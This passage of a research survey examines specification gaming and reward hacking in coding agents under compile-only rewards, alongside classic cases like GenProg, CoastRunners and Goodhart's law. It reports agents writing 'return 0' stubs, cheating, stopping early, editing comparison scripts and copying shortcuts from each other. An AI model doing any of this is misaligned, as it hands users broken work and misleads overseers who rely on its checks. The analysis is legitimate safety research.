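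Ozer and Nti studied time pressure, but only in written dilemmas where a model had to say what it would do. When models answered as themselves, they chose a shortcut in 1 of 700 dilemmas across all kinds of pressure. Such answers predict behaviour poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut in its 200 dilemmas but cheated in 86% of its coding runs.

Neither experiment measured how often coding agents take shortcuts when given less time or fewer tokens. A simple way to test this directly would be to give the same agents the same tasks with limits of, say, 10, 30 and 90 minutes, accept any code that compiles, and use a held-out check to count the stubs.

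Agents may also finish early when nobody has set a limit. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes agents that guess which tests the evaluation will run, write a few easy ones of their own, and stop as soon as those pass. In an example Fu takes from DeepMind research, the agent tests only that an empty list gives an empty list, then writes `return []`.

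Fu distinguishes this from reward hacking because the agent does not tamper with anything or exploit a loophole. It is specification gaming in the broader sense, with a specification the agent has set for itself. Stopping early also shortens t in the throughput formula, so a developer who selected for accepted work per hour would favour agents with this habit. Fu's account is a practitioner's observation without measured rates. Fu says the cause is still unclear and the problem tends to get worse in larger, more capable models.

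### Shortcuts that pass between agents

Running many agents in parallel raises throughput and also means that agents read each other's code. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested whether a shortcut can spread this way. They first trained small models until the models learned to make a test run report success for programs that did not solve the task. They then gave some of these models' accepted programs as examples to other agents without that training, and had those agents solve new tasks.

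Some strong models readily copied the shortcut. Claude Opus 4.7 used it in 51.5% of its programs after seeing three examples and in 84.9% after seeing ten. GPT-5.5 and most of the smaller models used it in less than 1%, though some of those smaller models may have been unable to reproduce it. The shortcut also spread through a shared memory and written plans.

Counting only first attempts understates the problem. When GPT-5.5 failed a task and received the error output, it then used the shortcut in 14.5% of cases after three examples and in 24.9% after ten.

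Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare shortcut grows more common. Each agent in a chain sees k accepted programs from the one before. Let x be the small share of those programs that use the shortcut. The chance that an agent sees one such program is then about k · x. Let θ be the probability that an agent who sees exactly one copies the trick successfully, and u the probability that an agent who sees none solves the task honestly. New shortcuts then appear at a rate of about k · x · θ, among accepted programs that appear at a rate of about u. From one agent to the next, the share is multiplied by

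```
R = k · θ / u
```

The shortcut spreads if R, the average number of new copies each shortcut leads to, is above 1, and dies out if R is below 1. Suppose each agent sees five programs and, when one of them uses the shortcut, copies it 8% of the time. R is then 0.5 on easy tasks, where 80% of honest attempts succeed, and 2 on hard tasks, where 20% succeed. R is higher on hard tasks because there are fewer successful honest programs, so each shortcut is a larger share of the programs agents see.

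In the experiments, honest solutions generally diluted the shortcut over the full set of tasks. But on tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro found hard, one version of the shortcut became more common along a chain of Gemini agents, even after the original source had left. The comments justifying the shortcut also became more frequent and more persuasive.

A stub might spread more easily than these tricks, since any model can write `return 0`, but Hu and colleagues did not test stubs. They also planted the shortcut, so their results don't show how often one would arise in an ordinary swarm. Ordinary swarms do have channels through which a shortcut could spread. Cursor's newer swarm has a folder of notes that agents write for each other, and the harness shows its index to every agent at the start.

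Task assignment can favour gaming even when no agent copies it. Hu and colleagues had a coordinating agent choose among four coders based on their earlier programs, test results and cost. One coder bypassed the tests, and several coordinators picked it more often than an honest version of the same model. A coordinator that uses a weak check to find reliable coders will tend to pick the gaming coder, because that coder has the better record. Each task it receives also shows the other coders more of its code.

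## Comparison with classic cases of specification gaming

Automated systems were passing checks without doing the intended task long before language models wrote code. The closest precedent for compile-only gaming is automated program repair, in which a system edits faulty software until it passes a set of tests. Other well-known cases come from a racing game, a simulated robot hand and experiments in artificial evolution. In each case the researchers reported the intended task, the check and the result, so readers can judge how closely the case resembles a model writing stubs for a compile-only reward.

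### Three ways to pass without doing the task

Some outputs leave out the task and pass because the check doesn't test for it. Others exploit a flaw in the checker or in a simulator, which then records a success that did not happen. Others alter the check itself, for instance by deleting the file that holds the right answers.

Specification gaming can exploit a bug in the check, tamper with the check, or pass a check that does not test the intended task. A case is of the third type if the output would still pass a bug-free, tamper-proof version of the same check. Compile-only stubs are of this type, because even a bug-free compiler accepts `return 0`.

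Krakovna and colleagues describe three challenges that roughly match these types: expressing the human idea of a task in a reward, avoiding mistaken assumptions about the setting (for example, that a simulator has no bugs), and preventing a system from tampering with its reward.

### GenProg's repairs

GenProg, first described in 2009, repairs C programs by imitating evolution. It makes many variants of a faulty program by deleting, copying and reordering statements, then runs each variant on a set of tests. Variants that pass more tests are used to produce more of the next round's variants. The search succeeds when a variant passes every test, including those that expose the bug.

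The developers wanted GenProg to fix the bug and leave everything else working, but the tests covered only part of that. Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, described an early example from his own work on the system. GenProg was given a small web server with a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to submit forms. None of the team's five tests needed POST requests to work, and GenProg's repair removed POST support altogether. After the team added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

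MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried the program-repair tool GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in sorted order. GenProg changed the program to always return an empty list, which passed because it has no numbers out of order. The tests worked as written, but they didn't check whether the output contained the same numbers as the input. Returning an empty list here is very similar to using `return 0` in the invoice function.

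In another experiment, the tests compared each variant's output with a file of trusted answers. One variant deleted the file and produced no output. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts, reports that many perfect scores then appeared at once. With the file missing, the test gave full marks to every variant, including the one that had deleted it. That variant altered the check, as agents in the *Call of Duty* decompilation project later tried to do by editing the comparison script.

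GenProg also exploited a flaw in a harness. When the team connected GenProg to the tests for PHP, two parts of the harness interpreted each test's status code differently, so a version of PHP that always crashed counted as passing.

Weimer recommends asking whether an empty program, an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes could pass a given test, and all three can pass one that checks only that the code compiles.

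### A recount of the patches

These stories don't show how often GenProg produced such repairs. In 2012, its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in large open-source programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches. It called a patch "plausible" if the patched program gave the right output for every input in the tests, and "correct" if the patch removed the defect.

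| GenProg's results | Patches | Defects covered |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as repairs | 414 | 55 |
| Plausible | 110 | 18 |
| Correct | 5 | 2 |

Almost three quarters of the reported patches gave wrong output on the same inputs that GenProg had used to accept them. Qi and colleagues trace this to "weak proxies", tests that check something less than whether the output is correct. For libtiff, a library for image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that a program ended with exit code 0, which means it reported no error. Of GenProg's 155 patches for libtiff, 137 passed without producing the right output.

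The exit-code test is the check in these older cases most similar to compilation. It requires the program to run, which compilation doesn't, but neither check tests the program's output. Qi and colleagues suggest that limited tests may work well enough for human developers because they understand the application and want to fix it.

Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion. Qi and colleagues count adding a `return` or `exit` statement as a deletion, because it stops the program from reaching the code that follows. Often, only one test used the broken feature, so removing the feature also removed the failure. In libtiff, a safety check against oversized numbers contained an error. The patches deleted the check, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code.

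If nearly all the plausible patches were deletions, a much simpler tool that could only delete code should do about as well. Qi and colleagues built such a tool, Kali, which removes a statement or block, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or inserts a `return`. In a function that returns an integer, Kali tries both `return 0` and `return -1`, so one of its standard repairs is the same as the invoice stub.

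Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. Deletion is sometimes the right repair. For two of the three defects that Kali repaired correctly, the program's developers had also only deleted an `if` statement. Qi and colleagues did not recommend Kali for fixing bugs, but they found that its patches often pointed to the line that needed changing.

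They also tested whether better checks would lead GenProg to better repairs. They corrected the faulty scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again on those cases. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After the researchers added tests for those errors too, it produced no patches.

One likely reason is that GenProg could rarely construct a correct patch. A later system, SPR, could generate correct patches for 20 of the defects, but GenProg could generate only 3 of those patches. The stricter tests blocked wrong patches but did not enable GenProg to construct more correct ones, much as stricter rules could not have made the 7-billion-parameter model described earlier good at writing graphics kernels.

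The search also had little feedback to guide it. For most defects, the original program already passed all but one test, so a partial repair usually scored no higher than no repair. Qi and colleagues point out that the search can then become almost random. It will probably return whichever kind of passing patch is easiest to find, and deletions are easy to find. Compile-only rewards are just as coarse, because code with one remaining error scores the same as code with fifty.

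GenProg's creators have defended some of its deletions. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch for a directory server, OpenLDAP, that removed a faulty loop for checking request tags. The patch limited the tags to 127, but the server defines only 30, so nothing changed in practice. Another patch closed a security hole in PHP but stopped PHP from replacing single characters in text. When the team replayed past web requests, the share of responses that changed was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

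Le Goues and colleagues also think it is probably too strict to call a patch correct only if it matches the developers' own. That is a fair objection to some evaluations, but it does not apply to the plausible GenProg patches that Qi and colleagues rejected, because they found an input that exposed the fault in each one. A better defence of GenProg's total is that 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to a program's behaviour, so there was no bug to fix.

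GenProg differs from compile-only training in two ways. It started with mostly working software, so its shortcut was to delete existing code. A coding agent that deletes a call does the same, but one that writes a stub never writes the required code. GenProg also began a new search for every bug, so a successful deletion in one program did not make deletions more likely in the next, whereas training on stubs changes what a model writes for later tasks.

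### The boat that did not finish the race

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the route. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers wanted an agent to finish the race quickly. They used the score as its reward, assuming that a high score would reflect good racing.

The trained agent steered the boat in circles in a lagoon, where it hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the course, yet the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

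The boat-racing game counted the points correctly, so this case also belongs with the outputs that omit the task. But circling scored more than any normal race could, so maximising the score meant giving up racing, whereas a compile-only reward permits stubs without requiring them. A throughput target is closer to the boat case, since it also lets an agent do better by repeating something small and quick.

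Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as rewards for intermediate steps, and such rewards can change which strategy scores best. In Tan's experiment, the 0.1 points a Dafny program earned for building also rewarded an intermediate step, although each program could earn them only once.

### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI proposed having people evaluate an agent's behaviour as one possible remedy, and suggested that a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method of this kind in 2017, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the system inferred a reward function from their choices and trained the agent on it.

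OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The human evaluators could check only what the video showed. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

This is a flaw in the checker. The evaluators were looking for the right thing, and with a better view they would have seen that the hand was empty. A compiler that accepts `return 0` is working correctly, because the code does compile. The case of the hand is more like that of code that an LLM judge accepts because it looks right.

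Training had reinforced only movements that people preferred on video, and a hand in front of the object looked like a grasp. Yet OpenAI writes that such agents "trick the evaluators".

### Jumping creatures, aircraft brakes and hidden growth

Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the anecdotes show what can happen but not how often.

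Peter Krcah wanted simulated creatures, built from blocks, that could jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Many runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced a tall tower that never moved. Krcah then changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures then had a heavy "head" on a long pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Without jumping, some of these creatures scored almost ten times as well as the earlier ones.

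Neither shortcut involved jumping, and both would have scored well even in a perfect simulation. Standing tall or falling over is easier to evolve than jumping, just as a stub is easier to write than working code. Krcah's second score ruled out the motionless tower but still did not require a jump. Banning one form of stub at a time could fail in the same way.

In 1997, Robert Feldt set up a search for software that would bring aircraft to a smooth stop on a carrier. A simulator calculated the forces on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot, and lower forces earned a better score. The search almost immediately produced near-perfect results. They relied on braking forces so large that the number overflowed the memory that held it and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no force. With correct arithmetic, they would have scored very badly. This exploit of a simulator flaw has little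 in common with compile-only stubs, which need no fault in the compiler.

Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. To study how they cope with mutations, he wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the surviving organisms stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs.

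Ofria then varied the inputs, but organisms evolved that performed the speed-enhancing tasks only some of the time, so some still passed the test. The problem ended when he measured replication in the main environment instead, because the flaw was that test conditions differed from normal ones. A program can't behave differently when an ordinary compiler checks it, since the compiler reads the code without running it, but it can when the check runs the code, as tests do.

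### What a language model brings to the task

The comparison with evolution is weakest on prior knowledge. Krcah's creatures and GenProg's variants arose from random changes, and the score was their only source of information about the goal. A language model has learned from a lot of human code and also receives the request in words. Before any compile-only training, it often tries to do what the user meant.

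At the start of Anwar and colleagues' experiment, about 75% of the Lean statements that compiled were also faithful to the problem. By comparison, less than 5% of GenProg's plausible patches were correct, although they had passed a stricter check than compilation. The tasks are too different to say how much of this gap comes from prior knowledge.

Program repair is a closer comparison. Prophet, a later repair system, learned the features of successful human patches from the history of open-source projects and used them to rank candidate patches for testing. It correctly patched 14 of the same 105 defects, compared with 2 for GenProg. But SPR, built by two of the same researchers without this learned ranking, had already correctly patched 12. Most of the improvement over GenProg therefore seems to come from a better set of candidates, and only a little from knowledge of human patches.

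Prior knowledge also gives a model more shortcuts. GenProg needed several rounds of random changes before a variant deleted the answer file. A coding agent's training data probably contains thousands of examples of suppressed errors and skipped tests, so the agent can use either technique on its first attempt.

A developer can tell a model which shortcuts to avoid. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, cheating stopped after they added one sentence saying that the specification took priority. GenProg could not read instructions, so its users had to change the tests or restrict what a program could do.

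A model can lose any of this knowledge through further training, as Huang and colleagues' compile-only run showed. The evolution cases are therefore a better guide to a model trained heavily on a weak check than to an agent whose weights stay fixed.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Wanted | Checked | Delivered | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compile-only stub | Working function | Code compiles | `return 0` | Leaves the task out |
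| GenProg, sorting | Sorted numbers | Output in order | Empty list | Leaves the task out |
| CoastRunners | Finished race | Game score | Circling for points | Leaves the task out |
| Krcah's creatures | High jumps | Height of a body part | Towers and somersaults | Leaves the task out |
| GenProg, PHP | Repaired program | Status code of the tests | Constant crash | Exploits a flaw |
| Grasping hand | Grasped object | Human view of a video | Hand in front of the object | Exploits a flaw |
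| Feldt's brakes | Gentle landing | Simulated forces | Force that overflowed to zero | Exploits a flaw |
| Ofria's organisms | No faster replication | Speed in a separate test | Slow only when tested | Exploits a flaw |
| GenProg, answer file | Repaired program | Match with trusted output | Deleted file | Alters the check |

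## The general logic of proxy objectives

Economists and AI researchers have both studied the structure that compile-only rewards, GenProg's tests and the boat race score share. Compiling, for example, is necessary for code to work but not sufficient. Such a measure can be good evidence of success until somebody optimises for it, and then become poor evidence without itself changing.

### What a passing build is worth as evidence

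Let P(works) be the share of a model's programs that do what the user asked, and P(compiles) the share that compile. Every working program also compiles, so the chance that a compiling program works is

```
P(works | compiles) = P(works) / P(compiles)
```

Suppose 40% of a model's programs compile and 20% work. A program that compiles then has a 50% chance of working. If the developer trains the model on compilation until all its programs compile, and the share that work falls to 5%, a program that compiles has only a 5% chance of working.

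| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 40% | 100% |
| Works | 20% | 5% |
| Works, if it compiles | 50% | 5% |
| Compiles, if it does not work | 25% | 100% |

The last row explains the loss. A check is informative only to the extent that bad programs fail it. Before training, three quarters of the programs that didn't work also failed to compile, so a pass raised the developer's estimate that a program worked from 20% to 50%. After training, the compiler's rules are the same, but every program that doesn't work now compiles, so a pass leaves her estimate at 5%, where it was before she ran the compiler.

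These numbers are invented, but in Anwar and colleagues' experiment the faithful share of the Lean statements that compiled also fell steeply.

Part of the relationship between compiling and working holds after any amount of training. Code that fails to compile still doesn't work as it stands, so the compile rate is an upper limit on the share of programs that work. If 10% of programs compile, at most 10% can work. Training that raises the compile rate raises this limit, but does not by itself make more programs work.

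### Goodhart's law and its variants

Economists call this loss of meaning Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. According to *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018), Goodhart and Crockett investigated in 1970 whether the money supply could signal later changes in output and prices. The relationship looked quite stable at first but did not last. In 1975 Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came from other writers in the 1990s.

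Goodhart's own wording is more useful here because it concerns a statistical regularity. Working code compiles as a matter of logic, and no pressure can change that. But developers observed that compiling code often works in cases where its writers were trying to do the task, and this regularity can collapse under pressure.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways a measure can fail and note that they often occur together. They call whoever chooses the measure the "regulator". For a coding agent, this is the developer who builds the harness.

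In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also fairly mild, since a team chosen by height should still beat one chosen at random. A harness that only filters a model's programs has this problem. In the worked example, half the programs the harness accepts don't work, compared with four in five without the filter.

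The extremal variant occurs when selection pushes a system outside the range where anyone has observed the relationship. Wind speed, for instance, depends on height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer. A single program can't have an extreme compile score, because it either compiles or doesn't, but a model can have an extreme compile rate. A developer who has seen only models with a 40% compile rate doesn't know what the compiling programs will look like at 100%. This variant describes the result of compile-only training well, but it doesn't explain why the programs changed.

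In the causal variant, the regulator's own action breaks the link between measure and goal. One form is "metric manipulation", as when a teacher changes the grades without students learning any more. A developer who removes a broken file so that the build passes does the same. If the agent makes that edit instead, the case is adversarial, because the agent is not the regulator.

Some cases in the "adversarial" group involve an opponent with its own plans. Others, which Manheim and Garrabrant call "cobra effects", need only an incentive. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In a "normal cobra effect", the regulator offers an incentive tied to the measure, and the agent finds a cause of the measure that the regulator had not observed or had assumed to be constant.

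This is the closest match for stubs. Whether a function attempts its task affects whether it compiles, but this hardly varies in ordinary code because people rarely submit an empty function as finished work. A developer who judges from ordinary code can overlook the effect. Once training rewards compilation, the share of empty functions starts to vary, and the compile rate rises with it. This can happen without the model having a hostile aim or knowing how the harness works.

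*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The worked example shows the strong form, because the share of working programs fell from 20% to 5%. If that share had stayed at 20% while the compile rate rose to 100%, the training would have been useless rather than harmful, but a pass would still have stopped distinguishing working programs from broken ones. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. This result is more relevant to open-ended scores than to a pass/fail check, which can overrate a program by at most one point.

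### Hackable and unhackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. For a language model, each setting of the weights gives a policy. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average rewards of policy π under two reward functions, here the proxy and the true reward. The two are "hackable", relative to some set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

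```
J₁(π) < J₁(π′)  and  J₂(π) > J₂(π′)
```

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that moving from π to π′ increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a plan that gains a point on the proxy can lose at most the one point for the kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the first is truly worth one point and the second two.

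The main theorem states when such safe proxies can exist. It assumes a finite number of situations and actions, a reward that depends only on the current situation and action, and a set of policies that contains an "open set". Roughly, the last condition means that some policy stays in the set when its action probabilities shift slightly in any direction. Under these conditions, an unhackable pair of rewards must either rank all policies in the same order or include a reward that gives every policy the same score. A proxy that leaves out anything of substance is therefore hackable. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy does not help, because they also contain an open set.

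However, if the set of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward and does not give them all the same score.

A pass/fail compile reward can be hackable or unhackable. It is unhackable if we consider a single task and only models that always write the same program for it, with a true reward of 1 if the program works and 0 otherwise. For the reward to be hackable, a program with a lower compile score would need a higher true reward, so it would have to work without compiling, which is impossible.

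The compile reward can be hackable if the models' output varies. For example, one model's programs might compile 40% of the time and work 20% of the time, while another's compile 100% of the time and work 5% of the time. Moving from the first model to the second raises the compile reward and lowers the true reward. With two tasks, the reward is hackable even if each model's output is fixed. A model that solves one task and fails to compile the other gets a lower compile score than a model that writes two stubs, which solve neither task.

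It is doubtful that the theorem strictly applies to a real language model. The model has far fewer weights than there are possible programs, so it cannot adjust each program's probability independently, and the set of policies it can represent may not contain an open set. But the two models in the example are enough to show that the reward is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues warn that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition requires only that some change in policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, not that training would find it. By that standard, a good test suite is normally hackable too, so the definition cannot show that compilation is a worse reward than tests.

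Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out. It applies only to proxies that are correlated with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the model before training. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. In the worked example, compiling and working have a correlation of about 0.61 before training, so compilation looks like a reasonable target. But many models could reach a 100% compile rate. One that always writes working code has a higher true reward than the starting model, while one that writes only stubs has a true reward of zero. Whether the compile reward is hackable in this sense depends on which of these models training produces.

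### Paying for speed when nobody measures correctness

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study a similar problem in employment, where an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. They mention the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking in order to teach the narrow skills tested. Incentive pay makes people work harder, but it also shifts their attention from one task to another.

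In the model, the worker receives a fixed wage plus a bonus for the measured result. The effect is strongest when the worker cares only about her total effort, not how she divides it between tasks. Any positive bonus then draws all her effort to the measured task. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best bonus is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a homeowner who can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not the contractor's attention to detail. The result holds even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk.

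Suppose a programmer has eight hours and spends h of them getting functions through the build quickly and 8 − h getting them right. The value to her firm is h · (8 − h), which is zero if she neglects either. On a fixed wage she is willing to divide her time as the firm asks, and four hours on each gives a value of 16. If the firm pays even a tiny bonus for every function that compiles, each hour spent on correctness costs her money, so she puts all eight hours into the build and the value drops to 0.

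Real tasks are rarely such perfect substitutes. In a more general version, with task 1 measured and task 2 not, the best bonus for task 1 is positive or negative according to the sign of

```
B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂
```

B₁ and B₂ are how much a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. C₁₂ measures how much work on one task adds to the cost of further work on the other, and C₂₂ measures how quickly the cost of further work on the unmeasured task rises. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller. If work on one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger.

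Work on correctness can speed an agent up or slow it down. An agent that understands the invoice data will get the types right, which helps the build, and will also be more likely to add up the correct invoices. But checking for partial payments takes time and doesn't help the build. When the agent can use stubs, nearly all the work on correctness slows it down. A firm that ranks agents by accepted changes per hour, with compilation as the only test of acceptance, would do better to give speed less weight until it can measure correctness.

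The comparison with workers has limits. Holmstrom and Milgrom explicitly assume that people do some work without a bonus, which makes a fixed wage worth paying. A language model has no wage, and the nearest equivalent is its tendency, from earlier training, to attempt what the user asks. Weaker incentives preserve that tendency but don't add skill. If the model can solve only one task in a hundred, the firm will mostly get honest failures instead of stubs.

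Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another. For code, this works only if the two kinds of task can be separated. During the Bun port, getting the packages to compile was a separate job, and Claude did it by emptying functions. Another suggestion is to restrict what the worker may do instead of changing her pay. A ban on editing the build settings is one such restriction.

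*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies their model to AI agents, where it argues that the structure of the performance measure is unusually transparent. A developer can read the exact code that computes a reward and look for what it omits before training starts, whereas an employer often has only a rough idea of what a sales figure leaves out.

### When an imperfect proxy is good enough

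People constantly use imperfect measures, mostly without disaster, and compiler feedback often does help coding agents. Skalse and colleagues accept that, with some care, reward hacking has usually been avoidable in practice. They cite Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built flawed rewards for nine settings and found hacking in only five.

Some errors in a proxy are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is wrong by the same amount for every output. The ranking is still correct, so choosing the highest-scoring output still chooses the best one. An error does harm only if it favours worse outputs that the optimisation can reach.

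A compile check favours stubs, but this matters little when doing the task is the easiest way to pass. When an agent has to rename a method throughout a project, for example, the compiler reports every call that still uses the old name. Fixing each call means changing one word, so a stub saves no work. On harder tasks, a stub can be easier than a real solution, so the same check may be adequate for a library that is common in the model's training data but fail for one that is rare there.

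A compile check is also fairly safe when the optimisation is weak. Suppose a harness draws n independent programs from the model in the worked example and keeps one that compiles, if there is one. The chance that it ends up with a working program is

```
0.5 · (1 − 0.6ⁿ)
```

This is 20% for one program, 44% for four, and approaches 50% as n grows. It never falls, because the harness cannot rank one compiling program above another.

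With a graded score, even selecting outputs too strongly for a high score can lower the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this for reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a large reward model in place of people. They treated its "gold" score as the true reward and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

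With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. For selection among n answers, the gold score followed the formula

```
R = d · (α − β · d)
```

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and any further optimisation lowers it. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed it for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so their gold scores fell more slowly. A KL penalty acted much like stopping the training early, although the researchers caution that this could depend on their settings. They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, because the optimised answers no longer resembled those on which the proxy had been trained.

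Later researchers found similar declines with other methods. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Rafailov and colleagues, who saw the same rise and fall in methods that use no separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the pattern remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* summarises a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which the true reward under an imperfect proxy can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on the conditions.

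The decline can also start very early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained for legal reasoning with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence at step 45 was only about 0.007. Over the whole run, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions dropped by 43 percentage points, and the model's answers grew longer, with more citations and legal jargon. A small KL divergence does not prove that the optimisation has been weak enough to avoid the decline, so developers have to measure the true result during training.

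A compile reward can also be adequate when another signal covers what it leaves out, as the LLM judge did in Huang and colleagues' Lean experiment. If every working program passes both checks, the formula from the start of the argument still applies, with P(passes both) in place of P(compiles). But the second check also becomes part of the target, so training can weaken the evidence the two checks provide together.

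A model can improve even as passing the checks becomes weaker evidence that a program works. Suppose that 10% of a model's programs pass both checks before training and 8% work, and that after training 60% pass and 30% work. The model now writes almost four times as many working programs, but the chance that a passing program works has fallen from 80% to 50%, so the developer has more reason to check each passing program.

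## What stronger checks catch and how they fail

A second check helps only if it rejects some of the useless programs that compile. Developers have tried comparing the code with a human solution, having a language model judge it, looking at a screenshot, and running tests. Each method catches stubs that a compiler accepts, but takes more work than compiling. Each also accepts some incorrect programs, and training or retrying against the check can make those kinds of programs more common.

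### Adding a second signal to the compiler

Jain, Adiole and colleagues made an early attempt in *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (2023). They used an approach they called RLCF, for "reinforcement learning with coordinated feedback", to train three small models to complete Java methods from a collection of 75,000 programs. They had the original version of each method but no tests for the programs.

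The harness first compiles the model's version. If compilation fails, the harness cuts the text off at the first error and gives a reward of −1 there. If it succeeds, a second model, called a discriminator, compares the version with the original without being told which is which. The discriminator gives a score between −1 and 1, with higher scores for versions that look more like the original. A bare `return 0` should score poorly if the original contains a loop.

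Jain and colleagues also tried each check alone. One task was to print "bust" if three numbers add up to at least 22, and "win" otherwise. The model trained with only the compiler wrote a program that passed every static check but made no sense. The model trained with only the discriminator wrote a program that closely resembled the original but contained trivial errors. Huang's team later saw the same two failures in Lean.

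The team then briefly fine-tuned each model on a set of short Java problems and tested it on the rest of the set. These are the results for the smallest model, with 350 million parameters and one attempt at each problem:

| Reward in the earlier training | Compiles | Also runs without crashing | Also passes the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 60.68% | 54.63% | 4.54% |
| Compiler only | 72.39% | 62.33% | 3.62% |
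| Compiler and discriminator | 71.82% | 63.58% | 5.08% |

Compile-only training reduced the share of correct programs by about a fifth. Running the code to check for crashes would not have revealed this, because the share of programs that ran without crashing rose by almost eight percentage points.

Compile-only training did not damage every model. In a 770-million-parameter model, the share of correct first attempts barely changed (4.17% before, 4.15% after), and the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts rose from 9.27% to 12.88%. The model was fine-tuned on ordinary solutions before the test, which may have undone some of its drift towards nonsense.

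RLCF needs an existing solution for every task. This requirement is easy to meet when training on old code, but a firm that asks for a new function has no solution to provide. The discriminator may also score a correct program too low if it solves the problem in an unusual way.

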